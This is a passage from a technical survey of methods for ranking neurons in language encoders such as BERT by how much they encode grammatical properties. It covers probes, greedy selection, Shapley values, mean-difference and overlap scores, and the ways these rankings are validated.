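For "eats", neuron 1 has an activation of 0.3. The density at 0.3 is 0.312 under the past Gaussian and 0.171 under the present one, so the probability of "present" is 0.171 / (0.312 + 0.171) = 0.35. The probe gets this verb wrong, with a loss of −log₂ 0.35 = 1.5 bits. The average loss over the four verbs is the uncertainty that remains once the neuron's activation is known. The uncertainty without any neuron is 1 bit.

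| Set | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.64 bits |
| Neuron 2 | 0.74 bits |
| Neuron 3 | 0.84 bits |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 0.64 bits |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | 0.43 bits |

The first step selects neuron 1. In the second step, neuron 2 adds nothing because it is a noisy copy of neuron 1, so the search selects neuron 3, even though it is the worst of the three on its own. The probe now gets all four verbs right. The search only had to select the relevant means and covariances to score the pairs.

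### The latent-variable probe

The probe of Stańczak and colleagues does not assume that activations are Gaussian. It is normally a linear classifier, and each training step uses a random subset of the neurons and sets the activations of the others to zero. A weight that helps only when certain other neurons are present does badly, so training favours weights that work reasonably well whichever neurons are missing. Greedy selection can then use the same weights for every set it considers.

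Formally, the subset C is a latent variable, meaning one that the data do not show. The probability of a label is an average over all possible subsets:

P(l | h) = Σ_C P(l | C, h) p(C)

Stańczak and colleagues give every subset the same prior probability p(C). The sum has 2^768 terms, so they maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. For each word, the bound is

E_q[log P(l, C | h)] + H(q)

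where q is a distribution over subsets that the probe learns along with its weights, E_q is the average over subsets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q. This is a lower bound because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, if two equally likely subsets give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the logarithm (base 2) of the average is −0.62, and the average of the logarithms is −0.74.

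Each training step draws five subsets from q and adjusts the classifier's weights to predict better from them. It also adjusts q to make subsets that give good predictions more likely. The entropy term keeps q from concentrating on a few subsets. Stańczak and colleagues multiplied this term by 0.01 because doing so gave slightly better results. The training objective is still a lower bound, but a looser one.

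They tried two forms of q. In Poisson sampling, each neuron d has a positive weight w_d and enters the subset with probability w_d / (1 + w_d), independently of the others. If all the weights are 1, each of the 768 neurons is included with probability 1/2, so nearly all subsets have between 340 and 430 neurons and the probe is almost never trained on subsets of ten.

Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then draws a subset of that size with probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights. For example, if three neurons have weights of 3, 1 and 1, the three possible pairs have products of 3, 3 and 1, so their probabilities are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. About one subset in fifteen has 50 neurons or fewer, the range that matters most for a ranking. This method needs more computation than plain Poisson sampling, which Stańczak and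 colleagues recommend for large experiments.

*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) applies the probe beyond BERT, combining it with greedy selection to find the most informative neurons in language models during training.

### How the probes compare

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on multilingual BERT, using 29 combinations of a language and a grammatical attribute, such as Polish tense or Arabic case. For each size below 768, they drew 100 random sets of neurons. The table shows the mean normalised mutual information:

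| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1067.08 |

The linear probe is best with all 768 neurons, the only condition it was trained for, but does badly when most are missing. Conditional Poisson sampling is best or tied for best with every smaller number of neurons.

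Mutual information can't be negative, but these numbers estimate a lower bound on it, which can fall below zero when the probe is confidently wrong. Suppose the labels have an entropy of 1 bit and the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for nine words and 0.0001 for a tenth. The tenth word alone has a loss of 13.3 bits, which brings the average loss to 1.34 bits. The estimate is then 1 − 1.34 = −0.34, although the probe is 90% accurate. A negative value means only that the probe failed to show any information in those neurons.

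This is also why the Gaussian probe does much better on accuracy. With 50 random neurons it averaged 80%, ahead of conditional Poisson at 73% and the linear probe at 59%. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, and the Gaussian probe often picks the right label even though its probabilities are far too extreme.

Outliers can make this certainty extreme. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 for both labels and a standard deviation of 1 for past verbs and 0.5 for present ones. An activation of 10 is extremely improbable under both Gaussians, but it favours "past" by about 215 bits. If the verb is present, that single neuron can badly distort the average over a hundred words, and each added neuron is another chance for such an error.

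The Gaussian probe's mean normalised mutual information makes it look worse than it usually is, because a few very low scores pull the mean down. With 50 random neurons, the mean was 0.18 for conditional Poisson and −1.20 for the Gaussian probe, but conditional Poisson scored higher in only 58% of the experiments. With 250 neurons, it scored higher in 99%.

Random sets test whether a probe works when neurons are missing, but not whether it finds good ones, so Stańczak and colleagues also ran greedy selection with each probe. For small sets, the Gaussian and conditional Poisson probes performed similarly, with the Gaussian slightly ahead on information. For larger sets, the latent-variable probes were far better. Either probe is a reasonable choice for finding the top ten neurons, but the Gaussian is risky for the top 100.

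These results don't test linear weight ranking. Stańczak and colleagues used a linear probe like that of Dalvi and colleagues, but selected its neurons greedily by log-likelihood instead of by weight. Unlike Durrani and colleagues, they also did not retrain the probe on the smaller sets. The −0.18 shows that the weights of a full linear probe transfer badly to small sets, but the neurons with the largest weights could still be good ones.

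Sharing one set of weights across all subsets has a price. On six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for every random set:

| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Retrained for each set | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

With 50 neurons, the shared weights recover a little under 60% of what retraining does, and with ten neurons, only 40%. The loss is greatest for small sets, which determine the top of the ranking. But retraining took several hours for English number alone, while the Poisson, linear and Gaussian probes needed minutes or seconds. A sensible compromise is to select neurons with a shared probe, then train a new probe on the final set to measure how much information those neurons hold.

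### Neurons that are informative only together

Greedy selection can miss neurons that carry no information separately but a lot in combination. The standard example is the exclusive or (XOR). Suppose two neurons are each on half the time, independently of each other, and a noun is plural when exactly one of them is on:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | singular |
| off | on | plural |
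| on | off | plural |
| on | on | singular |

Knowing whether neuron 1 is on leaves the noun equally likely to be singular or plural, and the same is true of neuron 2. Each neuron alone provides 0 bits of information about the noun's number, but together they provide the full 1 bit. In the first greedy step, both score no better than noise, and any neuron with even 0.01 bits ranks above them. The search finds the pair only if it happens to select one of them, after which the other becomes the best choice.

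The type of probe also matters. A linear probe can't learn XOR even when it has both neurons, but the Gaussian probe can, because the neurons are positively correlated for singular nouns and negatively correlated for plural ones. The Gaussian probe could also score all 294,528 pairs without retraining, which would find an XOR pair that greedy selection misses. The latent-variable method also works with non-linear classifiers. In a test on selected combinations, adding a hidden layer raised the normalised mutual information for 50 random neurons from 0.21 to 0.26, so a linear classifier misses some information, but not much.

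*Estimation and Inference with Trees and Forests in High Dimensions* (2020) analyses greedy algorithms on functions of two on/off variables. Among functions that treat the two variables alike, only exact XOR gives a greedy algorithm no signal from either variable alone. Any imbalance gives each variable some signal of its own, though it may be weak. It is unclear how often language encoders contain pairs of neurons that come close to XOR.

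*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which is about choosing medical tests one at a time, gives a milder example of the problem, in which the target is the sum of two independent Gaussian variables and some noise. Each variable alone provides 0.29 bits about the target, but together they provide 0.79 bits, more than twice as much. Greedy selection has a firm guarantee only if returns diminish, meaning that a variable never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. This holds if the variables are independent within each label, which is unlikely for an encoder's neurons.

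Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio γ, which measures how close a problem comes to diminishing returns. It compares what variables add individually with what they add as a group, and takes the worst case. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score, which is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. For XOR, γ is 0, so the guarantee is lost. Das and Kempe used the ratio to explain why greedy selection often works well even when variables are highly correlated. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to neuron rankings, because it requires a score that never falls as the set grows, and a probe's estimate can fall.

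### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give a neuron credit for what it adds in combination with others. The method adds neurons one at a time in a random order and records how much each improves the score. A neuron's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. In the XOR example, whichever neuron enters first adds 0 bits and the second adds 1 bit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 bits and both rank high.

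Computing exact Shapley values is impractical. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the number of evaluations for the 32 layers of a language model at 32 × 2^32, or about 137 billion, and an encoder has far more than 32 neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the method practical for large image networks by sampling random orders, skipping sets too small for the network to function, and concentrating the sampling on neurons near the boundary of the top 100. Even so, ranking the 17,216 filters of one network took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the top 20 filters cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones had no effect. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the same shortcuts to decide which filters to freeze when a network learns a new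 task.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) calculated Shapley values for the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which are large blocks of the network rather than single neurons. With 1,000 random orders, this took almost nine days on one graphics card.

Much of this computation goes into running the whole network for every set, and a probe takes far less to evaluate. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, calculated Shapley values for the neurons of classifiers that detect concepts such as "bird" in the activations of image networks. The calculation took about five minutes on one graphics card. They then trained new classifiers on 20 neurons and used them to locate objects in images. Neurons chosen by Shapley value worked better than those chosen by classifier weight.

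The same approach should be feasible for linguistic properties. Using 1,000 random orders of 768 neurons would require 768,000 evaluations but no retraining. The conditional Poisson probe seems better suited to this than the Gaussian one, whose huge errors on large sets of neurons would dominate the averages.

A high Shapley value doesn't mean that a neuron belongs in the best small set. Two identical neurons that each carry 1 bit get 0.5 bits apiece, because whichever is added first contributes the whole bit and the other contributes nothing. The neurons in the XOR pair get the same values, even though both are needed to provide any information, while one of the duplicates is enough. Dixit and colleagues make the same point about individual contributions and suggest analysing pairs of neurons to tell such cases apart.

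## Ranking neurons from their activations alone

If a neuron's average activation is much higher for past verbs than for present ones, the neuron carries information about tense. Ranking neurons by such differences requires no classifier and no search for penalty strengths. But it scores each neuron separately, while the weight a probe gives a neuron also depends on the other neurons. A neuron can therefore have one of the largest weights in a probe and still come last in a ranking by averages.

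### Mean differences

Antverg and Belinkov introduced mean-difference ranking under the name Probeless. For each label z, they average the activation vectors of all words with that label, which gives a vector q(z). They then add up the absolute differences between these averages over all pairs of labels:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

The neuron with the highest value in r ranks first. The calculation only involves averaging and sorting, so Antverg and Belinkov describe it as much faster than training a linear probe or running the Gaussian probe's greedy search.

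With two labels, the score is simply the distance between the two averages. This invented example has three equally common labels for grammatical gender:

| Neuron | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter | Sum over pairs | Masculine minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.0 = 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.4 | −0.90 |

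Neuron 3 ranks first. Neurons 1 and 2 tie, although neuron 1 has the same average for feminine and neuter words and neuron 2 has a different average for each gender. With three labels, the sum is always twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle average does not affect it.

With many labels, the sum favours neurons that split the labels into large groups. Suppose there are 20 part-of-speech tags. A neuron with an average activation of 1 for one tag and 0 for the other 19 scores 19. A neuron with an average activation of 0.2 for ten tags and 0 for the other ten scores 0.2 × 100 = 20, because 100 pairs of tags differ. Linear weight ranking tends to favour the first kind of neuron.

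Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, rank neurons for one label at a time. They score each neuron by its average activation over words with the label minus its average over all other words, as in the last column of the table. Their formula keeps the sign of this difference, so for masculine words it ranks the neurons 1, 2, 3. Ranking by absolute value would give 1, 3, 2.

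The sign matters in real encoders too. Bau and colleagues found a tense neuron whose activation is negative for past verbs, so a signed ranking for past tense would put it near the bottom. Ranking by absolute value is better unless the researcher wants only neurons with high activations for the label.

The two versions also use different comparison words. Antverg and Belinkov compare past verbs only with other verbs that have a tense. Fan and colleagues' definition uses all other words in the corpus, so a high score for past verbs may only mean that the neuron responds to verbs in general.

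### Overlap with the labelled words

The intersection-over-union score, or IoU, treats a neuron as a detector that is either on or off. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used it to find the best description of a given neuron, mostly in an image network. Fan and colleagues turned the search around and used the same score to find the best neurons for a given label:

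1. Choose a threshold and mark the words on which the neuron's activation is above it.
2. Mark the words that carry the label.
3. Divide the number of words with both marks by the number with at least one.

Suppose a text has ten words, four of which are past verbs: "walked", "saw", "held" and "said". Neuron 1 is most active on "walked", "saw", "runs" and "house", in that order. Neuron 2 is most active on "runs", "walked", "saw" and "held". Their scores depend on how many words the threshold lets through:

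| Words above the threshold | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Top 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Top 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Neuron 1 ranks higher at a high threshold because its strongest activations are all on past verbs, but neuron 2 ranks higher at a lower threshold because it activates on more past verbs.

The threshold also limits how high the score can be. For the image network, Mu and Andreas kept only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. In Fan and colleagues' data, half the words carry the label, so a neuron that is on for 0.5% of the words could score at most 0.01. With 1,000 words, each neuron would be on for five, so the 768 neurons would have only six possible scores and most would tie with many others.

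Using the same fixed threshold for every neuron can make IoU favour neurons that are always on. For a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was above zero. If half the words carry the label, a neuron that is always on scores 0.5, while a neuron that is on for 40% of the labelled words and no others scores 0.4. Fan and colleagues suspect that IoU selects such always-active neurons. Setting a separate threshold for each neuron, so that every neuron is on for the same share of words, prevents this. It also makes the score independent of the neuron's scale, because only the order of the activations matters.

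Neither kind of threshold detects a neuron that marks past tense with strongly negative values. This mattered less for Mu and Andreas's sentence network, whose neurons can't be negative, but the outputs of BERT's layers can be. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) replaces the threshold with a range, so that a neuron counts as on when its activation lies between two limits. A range of strongly negative values would detect the tense neuron. But trying several ranges for every neuron also makes it more likely that a neuron will match the label by chance.

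### Correlation across networks

Cross-model correlation is a label-free search for neurons that recur in separately trained networks. For each pair of languages, Dalvi and colleagues trained three translation networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights and a different third of the data. They ran the same words through all three and scored each neuron by its highest Pearson correlation with any neuron in the other two. This correlation is 1 if two neurons rise and fall exactly together, −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

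The formula that Dalvi and colleagues give has no absolute value, while that of Bau and colleagues does:

score(x) = max |ρ(x, y)|, over all neurons y in the other networks

The absolute value of the correlation is safer than the signed value, because a network can represent past tense with either high or low activations. Among the 18 networks that Bau and colleagues trained, a tense neuron from an English–Arabic network had a correlation of 0.66 with a neuron in another English–Arabic network and −0.69 with one in an English–French network. A signed score would miss the stronger match, with the English–French network.

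Bau and colleagues also tried stricter and looser versions. A stricter one takes a neuron's best match in each of the other networks and uses the weakest as the score. A neuron with best matches of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 then ranks below one with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, although the maximum would put it first. A looser one predicts the neuron from all the neurons of another network together, so it also captures information spread across many of them.

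All these versions rank neurons for the network's own task, not for a linguistic property. Many of the top neurons in translation networks track a word's position in the sentence. In one English–Spanish network, the weakest-match ranking's top ten included eight neurons for which position explained over 60% of the variance. In the prediction-based ranking, word identity explained over 80% of the variance in seven of the top ten.

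Grammatical neurons can also rank high, but only if the task requires them. Bau and colleagues also trained networks that only copied English sentences, and the tense neuron's correlations with neurons in these networks were at most 0.33 in absolute value. The rank of a property's best neuron also varies between networks. In all three English–Chinese networks, the neuron that best detected text inside brackets or quotation marks ranked fifth by maximum correlation. In one English–French network, the best neuron for this property ranked 140th and was a weaker detector.

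A researcher who wants to study tense therefore still needs labels to find out which of the top neurons respond to it. The method also requires several trained networks, and large models take a lot of compute to train. Dalvi and colleagues tried to get by with a single network by ranking neurons by their variance or their distance from the mean. The top 50 neurons in these rankings overlapped by less than 10% with the top 50 by cross-model correlation, and deleting them damaged the translations less than deleting the top neurons by correlation did.

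### Why weights and mean differences can disagree

A linear probe may need a neuron that carries no information about the label, because it can use that neuron to remove noise from another. In this invented example, neuron 1 carries a tense signal (1 for past, −1 for present) plus some noise, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise:

| Verb | Label | Signal | Noise | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
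|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | past | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| saw | past | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| runs | present | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| eats | present | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

A single threshold on neuron 1 classifies at most three of the four verbs correctly. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 removes the noise and leaves only the signal, so the best linear probe gives them weights of 1 and −1. The two neurons therefore tie when ranked by absolute weight. Ranking by mean difference puts neuron 1 first, because its mean differs by 2 between the tenses, while neuron 2 averages 0 for both.

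Statisticians call a variable like neuron 2 a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model that predicts the disease may still need the patient's age as an input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same problem in brain recordings, where researchers often took large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. In one example, two classes have different averages in channel 1 but the same average in channel 2. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 1 alone correlates with the class at 0.83, and the weighted combination at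 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish between a filter and a pattern. The filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. The pattern gives the strength of that signal in each channel. For a linear probe with a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each neuron and the probe's output:

a ∝ Σ_x w = Cov(x, w · x)

Here w is the weight vector and Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example with four verbs, the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. Its covariance with neuron 1 is (4 − 2 − 2 + 4) / 4 = 1, and its covariance with neuron 2 is (3 − 3 − 3 + 3) / 4 = 0. The pattern is therefore 1 and 0, although the weights are 1 and −1.

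If the probe is fitted by least squares and has two labels, the pattern is exactly proportional to the mean differences. For a penalized logistic probe, it is only approximately proportional. One matrix multiplication converts a trained probe's weights to a pattern, but the resulting ranking will often be close to the ranking by mean differences, which needs no probe.

Penalties on the weights do not remove the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, a known signal and a strong distractor, and measured how closely each method recovered the channels that carried the signal. The weights of an unpenalized classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the converted patterns and the simple covariances with the label reached 0.96 to 0.99. Elastic net probably doesn't solve the problem either,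 because weights match the pattern in general only if the channels are uncorrelated, and encoders contain duplicate neurons, which are correlated.

Which score to use depends on the aim. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function is located, with a device that reads a paralysed patient's intentions and only has to be accurate. Neuron 2 is valuable to a researcher who wants to predict tense from as few neurons as possible, and weights or a subset search can find it. It would mislead a researcher who wants to know which neurons change with tense, and mean differences correctly leave it out. IoU suits finding a neuron that works as a detector by itself, and cross-model correlation suits finding neurons that recur whenever a network learns the task. Such extreme disagreements may be uncommon, since Antverg and Belinkov found that linear weight and mean-difference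 rankings usually overlap more with each other than with the Gaussian ranking.

### Variance, duplicates and combinations

The mean difference does not measure how much activations vary within each label. Suppose two neurons both have a mean difference of 1 between past and present verbs, and their activations follow a bell curve within each label. The first has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each label, so a threshold halfway between its averages classifies 84% of verbs correctly. The second has a standard deviation of 5, so the same method classifies only 54% correctly, barely better than guessing. Ranking by mean difference still places them equally. A neuron with equal averages but a different spread for each tense scores zero, although the Gaussian probe can use the difference in spread.

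Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its mean difference by 10, whereas it divides the neuron's weight in a probe without penalties by 10. Outlier dimensions can therefore rank at the top by mean difference. With two equally common labels, an outlier with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.05 with tense has a mean difference of 5, while an ordinary neuron with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 has a mean difference of 1.2.

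Dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation corrects this. Fan and colleagues propose a variant called MeanSelect, which divides instead by the range of the neuron's activations on the labelled words. The range depends only on the highest and lowest activations, so one unusual word can push a good neuron far down the ranking.

Standardising also has a drawback. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, correlation with the label recovered the true pattern less well (0.87) than covariance did, because it missed channels where the distractor covered a strong signal. Neuron 1 in the noise example would drop in the ranking for the same reason. Raw differences are better for finding where a signal is present, as long as outliers don't dominate them, while standardised differences are better for finding neurons from which the signal is easy to read.

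Ranking by mean difference also doesn't account for duplicates. Ten identical neurons get the same score, so the top ten may all carry the same signal. The ranking is useful for finding every neuron that carries the signal, but poor for choosing a small set for prediction. Neurons that are informative only in combination, like the XOR pair, score zero and rank last.

A mean difference can come from anything that correlates with the label. If past verbs tend to occur later in the sentence than present ones, a neuron that tracks position will get a high score for tense. A probe can give such a neuron little weight if other neurons carry tense more directly, but a mean difference can't distinguish neurons that track position from neurons that track tense. Comparing past and present verbs from similar positions can reduce this problem.

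## Checking whether a ranking is any good

There is no known best ordering of neurons, so researchers check a ranking indirectly. They measure how well a probe predicts the property from the top neurons, how many of the same neurons other methods choose, and how much the ranking changes with new data. A bad ranking can still pass these checks, often because so many neurons carry the same information that a probe can predict the property fairly well from almost any selection of them.

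### Masking and retraining

Masking tests the top neurons with the probe that produced the ranking. The researcher sets the activations of all other neurons to zero in the test data and measures the probe's accuracy without changing its weights. In retraining, the researcher trains a new probe on the top neurons alone. In both cases, the researcher repeats the test with the bottom neurons, which should give lower accuracy.

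Dalvi and colleagues applied both checks to English parts of speech in a translation encoder with about 2,000 neurons. The probe scored 93.5% using all the neurons.

| Neurons kept | Masking: top | Masking: bottom | Retraining: top | Retraining: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

With 10% of the neurons, the gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons is 54.0 points under masking but 8.5 under retraining. Masking measures how much the original probe relies on the neurons, while retraining measures how well a new probe can predict the property from them.

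When neurons are duplicated, masking neurons and reusing the old probe can give a very different result from training a new probe on the neurons that remain. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are identical, each predicts tense perfectly, and an L1 penalty has given them weights of 1 and 0, so neuron 2 ranks last. If masking leaves only neuron 2, the old probe multiplies that neuron's activations by zero and gives every verb the same label. A new probe trained on neuron 2 gives it a nonzero weight and labels every verb correctly.

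The 80.6% for the bottom neurons therefore implies that even they hold a lot of information about parts of speech. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the encoder, but unevenly, since the top neurons still do better. A neuron with a low rank can still be informative, and high accuracy for the top neurons is weak evidence for a ranking unless other sets of the same size do much worse.

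Averaged over all tasks, retraining on the top 10% of neurons beat retraining on the bottom 10% by 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 points in the translation encoders. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation encoders distribute information more widely. They add that the architecture could also explain the difference, because their translation encoders read a sentence in both directions and their language models in only one.

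Masking is a partly circular test when the ranking comes from the same probe's weights. A neuron with a tiny weight barely affects the probe's output, whatever it encodes, so the bottom neurons are almost certain to score poorly. They scored 15.8%, close to the 14.3% of the most heavily penalised probes, which presumably gave every word the same tag. The result mostly confirms that neurons with small weights have little effect on this probe's output.

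Setting a masked neuron to zero can also give it a value it rarely takes. If a neuron's activation is always near 5, the probe has learned its other weights with that nearly constant contribution included, so zeroing the neuron shifts the labels' scores. Replacing each masked activation with the neuron's mean avoids this. If the activations are standardised, zero is already the mean.

A researcher can also mask the top neurons and keep the rest. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained probes to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. An L1 penalty selected between 53 and 92 of 9,216 neurons, depending on the generator and the data. A probe that used only the most consistently selected neurons scored 86.5% to 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe using all neurons. But when they replaced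 the selected neurons' activations with their means, the full probe lost at most 0.11 points for five generators and 1.06 points for the sixth. The loss was small because thousands of other neurons carry similar information.

### What to compare the accuracy with

Dalvi and colleagues' full probe reaches 93.5% accuracy, only slightly better than the 91.6% of their most-frequent-tag baseline, which doesn't use the network. A probe retrained on the top 20% of neurons scores 91.2%, slightly below the baseline. These accuracies therefore can't show that the top neurons encode anything about parts of speech beyond which word is present.

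The result is clearer for semantic tags, which mark categories such as locations and months. Probes retrained on the top 10% and 20% of neurons score 85.6% and 87.8%, both above the baseline's 84.2% but below the full probe's 90.1%.

Randomly chosen neurons are a more useful comparison than the bottom ones. A ranking that only puts the worst neurons last would beat the bottom neurons easily, even if its top neurons were no better than average. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of BERT's neurons and masked the others:

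| Neurons kept | Parts of speech | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.04% | 92.16% |
| Top 20% | 90.16% | 75.13% |
| Random 20% | 28.45% | 71.11% |
| Bottom 20% | 16.86% | 59.13% |

For CCG supertags, the top neurons beat the random ones by only 4 points. Durrani and colleagues think this is because the task is complex, which distributes the information across the network. The penalties may also contribute. The automatic search chose much weaker penalties for CCG supertags than for parts of speech, so the CCG probe probably spread its weight over more neurons and lost less when most of them were masked.

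Random neurons do much better when researchers retrain the probe. Fan and colleagues trained linear probes without penalties to distinguish words with a given part-of-speech tag from an equal number of other words. The table shows the average accuracy over all tags and all layers of BERT:

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Mean difference | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
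| Intersection over union | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Linear weight, L1 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Linear weight, L2 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so 30 random neurons achieve most of the best ranking's improvement over chance. Mean-difference ranking beats random selection by 11 points with 30 neurons, but by only 4 points with 100. Retraining is therefore most informative with small sets, where a random selection is likely to miss useful neurons.

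### Memorised words

Random neurons may do well partly because the probe can memorise words' tags, and a few dozen activations can be enough for it to recognise those words. Low selectivity, which is a small gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on a control task with random labels, is a warning sign of memorisation.

For parts of speech in BERT, Durrani and colleagues' probe was much more selective with the top 400 neurons than with all of them. Subtracting the selectivity from the accuracy on the real tags gives the accuracy on the random labels:

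| Neurons | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 | 96.04% | 81.59% | 14.45 |
| Top 400 | 95.86% | 64.18% | 31.68 |

Accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, so selectivity rose almost entirely because the probe memorised less well. The pattern was similar for semantic tags, where selectivity rose from 5.77 to 27.17 points with 400 neurons. It was weaker for CCG supertags, where the probe needed 1,500 neurons and selectivity rose from 7.33 to 15.06.

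This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can predict parts of speech with less help from memorisation. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is good, because a probe on any 400 neurons has 25 times fewer weights than the full probe and so less room to memorise. Comparing the selectivity with that of 400 random neurons would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right ones.

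Splitting the data by lemma, or dictionary form, prevents this kind of memorisation more directly. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) put all forms of a lemma in the same part of the data. If "walk", "walks" and "walked" are in the training part, the probe has to be tested on the tense of verbs that were not in its training data, such as "jumped". They also discard lemmas that occur fewer than 20 times in their part of the data.

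Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use the standard treebank splits instead, so the same word can appear in both training and test data. They also drop labels with few word forms, which makes memorisation harder, according to Antverg and Belinkov. A lemma split is stricter, and it works well for tense because thousands of verbs have it. It works less well for determiners, because English has few of them and "the" and "a" account for most of their occurrences. If both end up in the training part, the test part has hardly any determiners.

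A lemma split also leaves the control task with little to measure. No probe can predict a random label for a word it has not seen, so accuracy on the random labels should fall to chance. The two remedies are therefore alternatives, because a lemma split removes the memorisation that a control task estimates in an ordinary split.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers have usually tested each ranking with the probe that produced it. This confounds the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In this invented example, methods A and B each have a probe and a ranking, and the table shows the accuracy of every combination with the top 50 neurons:

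| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 85% | 90% |
| Probe B | 72% | 80% |

When each ranking is paired with its own probe, method A scores 85% and method B scores 80%. But both probes score higher with B's ranking than with A's, so A's lead comes from its better probe, despite its worse ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov call this the first of two pitfalls in neuron analysis; the other concerns whether the network uses the neurons. To separate the two factors, they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on neurons from seven rankings: the linear weight, Gaussian and mean-difference rankings, the same three in reverse, and a random one. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, with up to 150 neurons each.

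Their linear weight ranking sorts neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels. This differs slightly from the original algorithm by Dalvi and colleagues, which they changed because it gives every label about the same number of places at the top. If label A has ten important neurons and label B only two, the original algorithm would fill the first ten places with five neurons for each label, and three of B's five would be unimportant. Averaging gave better results in early experiments.

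In almost half of the 156 settings, every ranking beat random selection and random selection beat every reversed ranking, as expected. The other settings fell into two patterns in which the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons.

In one pattern, the Gaussian probe beat the linear probe beyond a certain number of neurons, even when the Gaussian probe used a random or reversed ranking and the linear probe used its own ranking in the right order. Most part-of-speech settings showed this pattern. Antverg and Belinkov attribute it to memorisation, because the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one on large enough sets of neurons, and part-of-speech data contain many function words that are easy to memorise.

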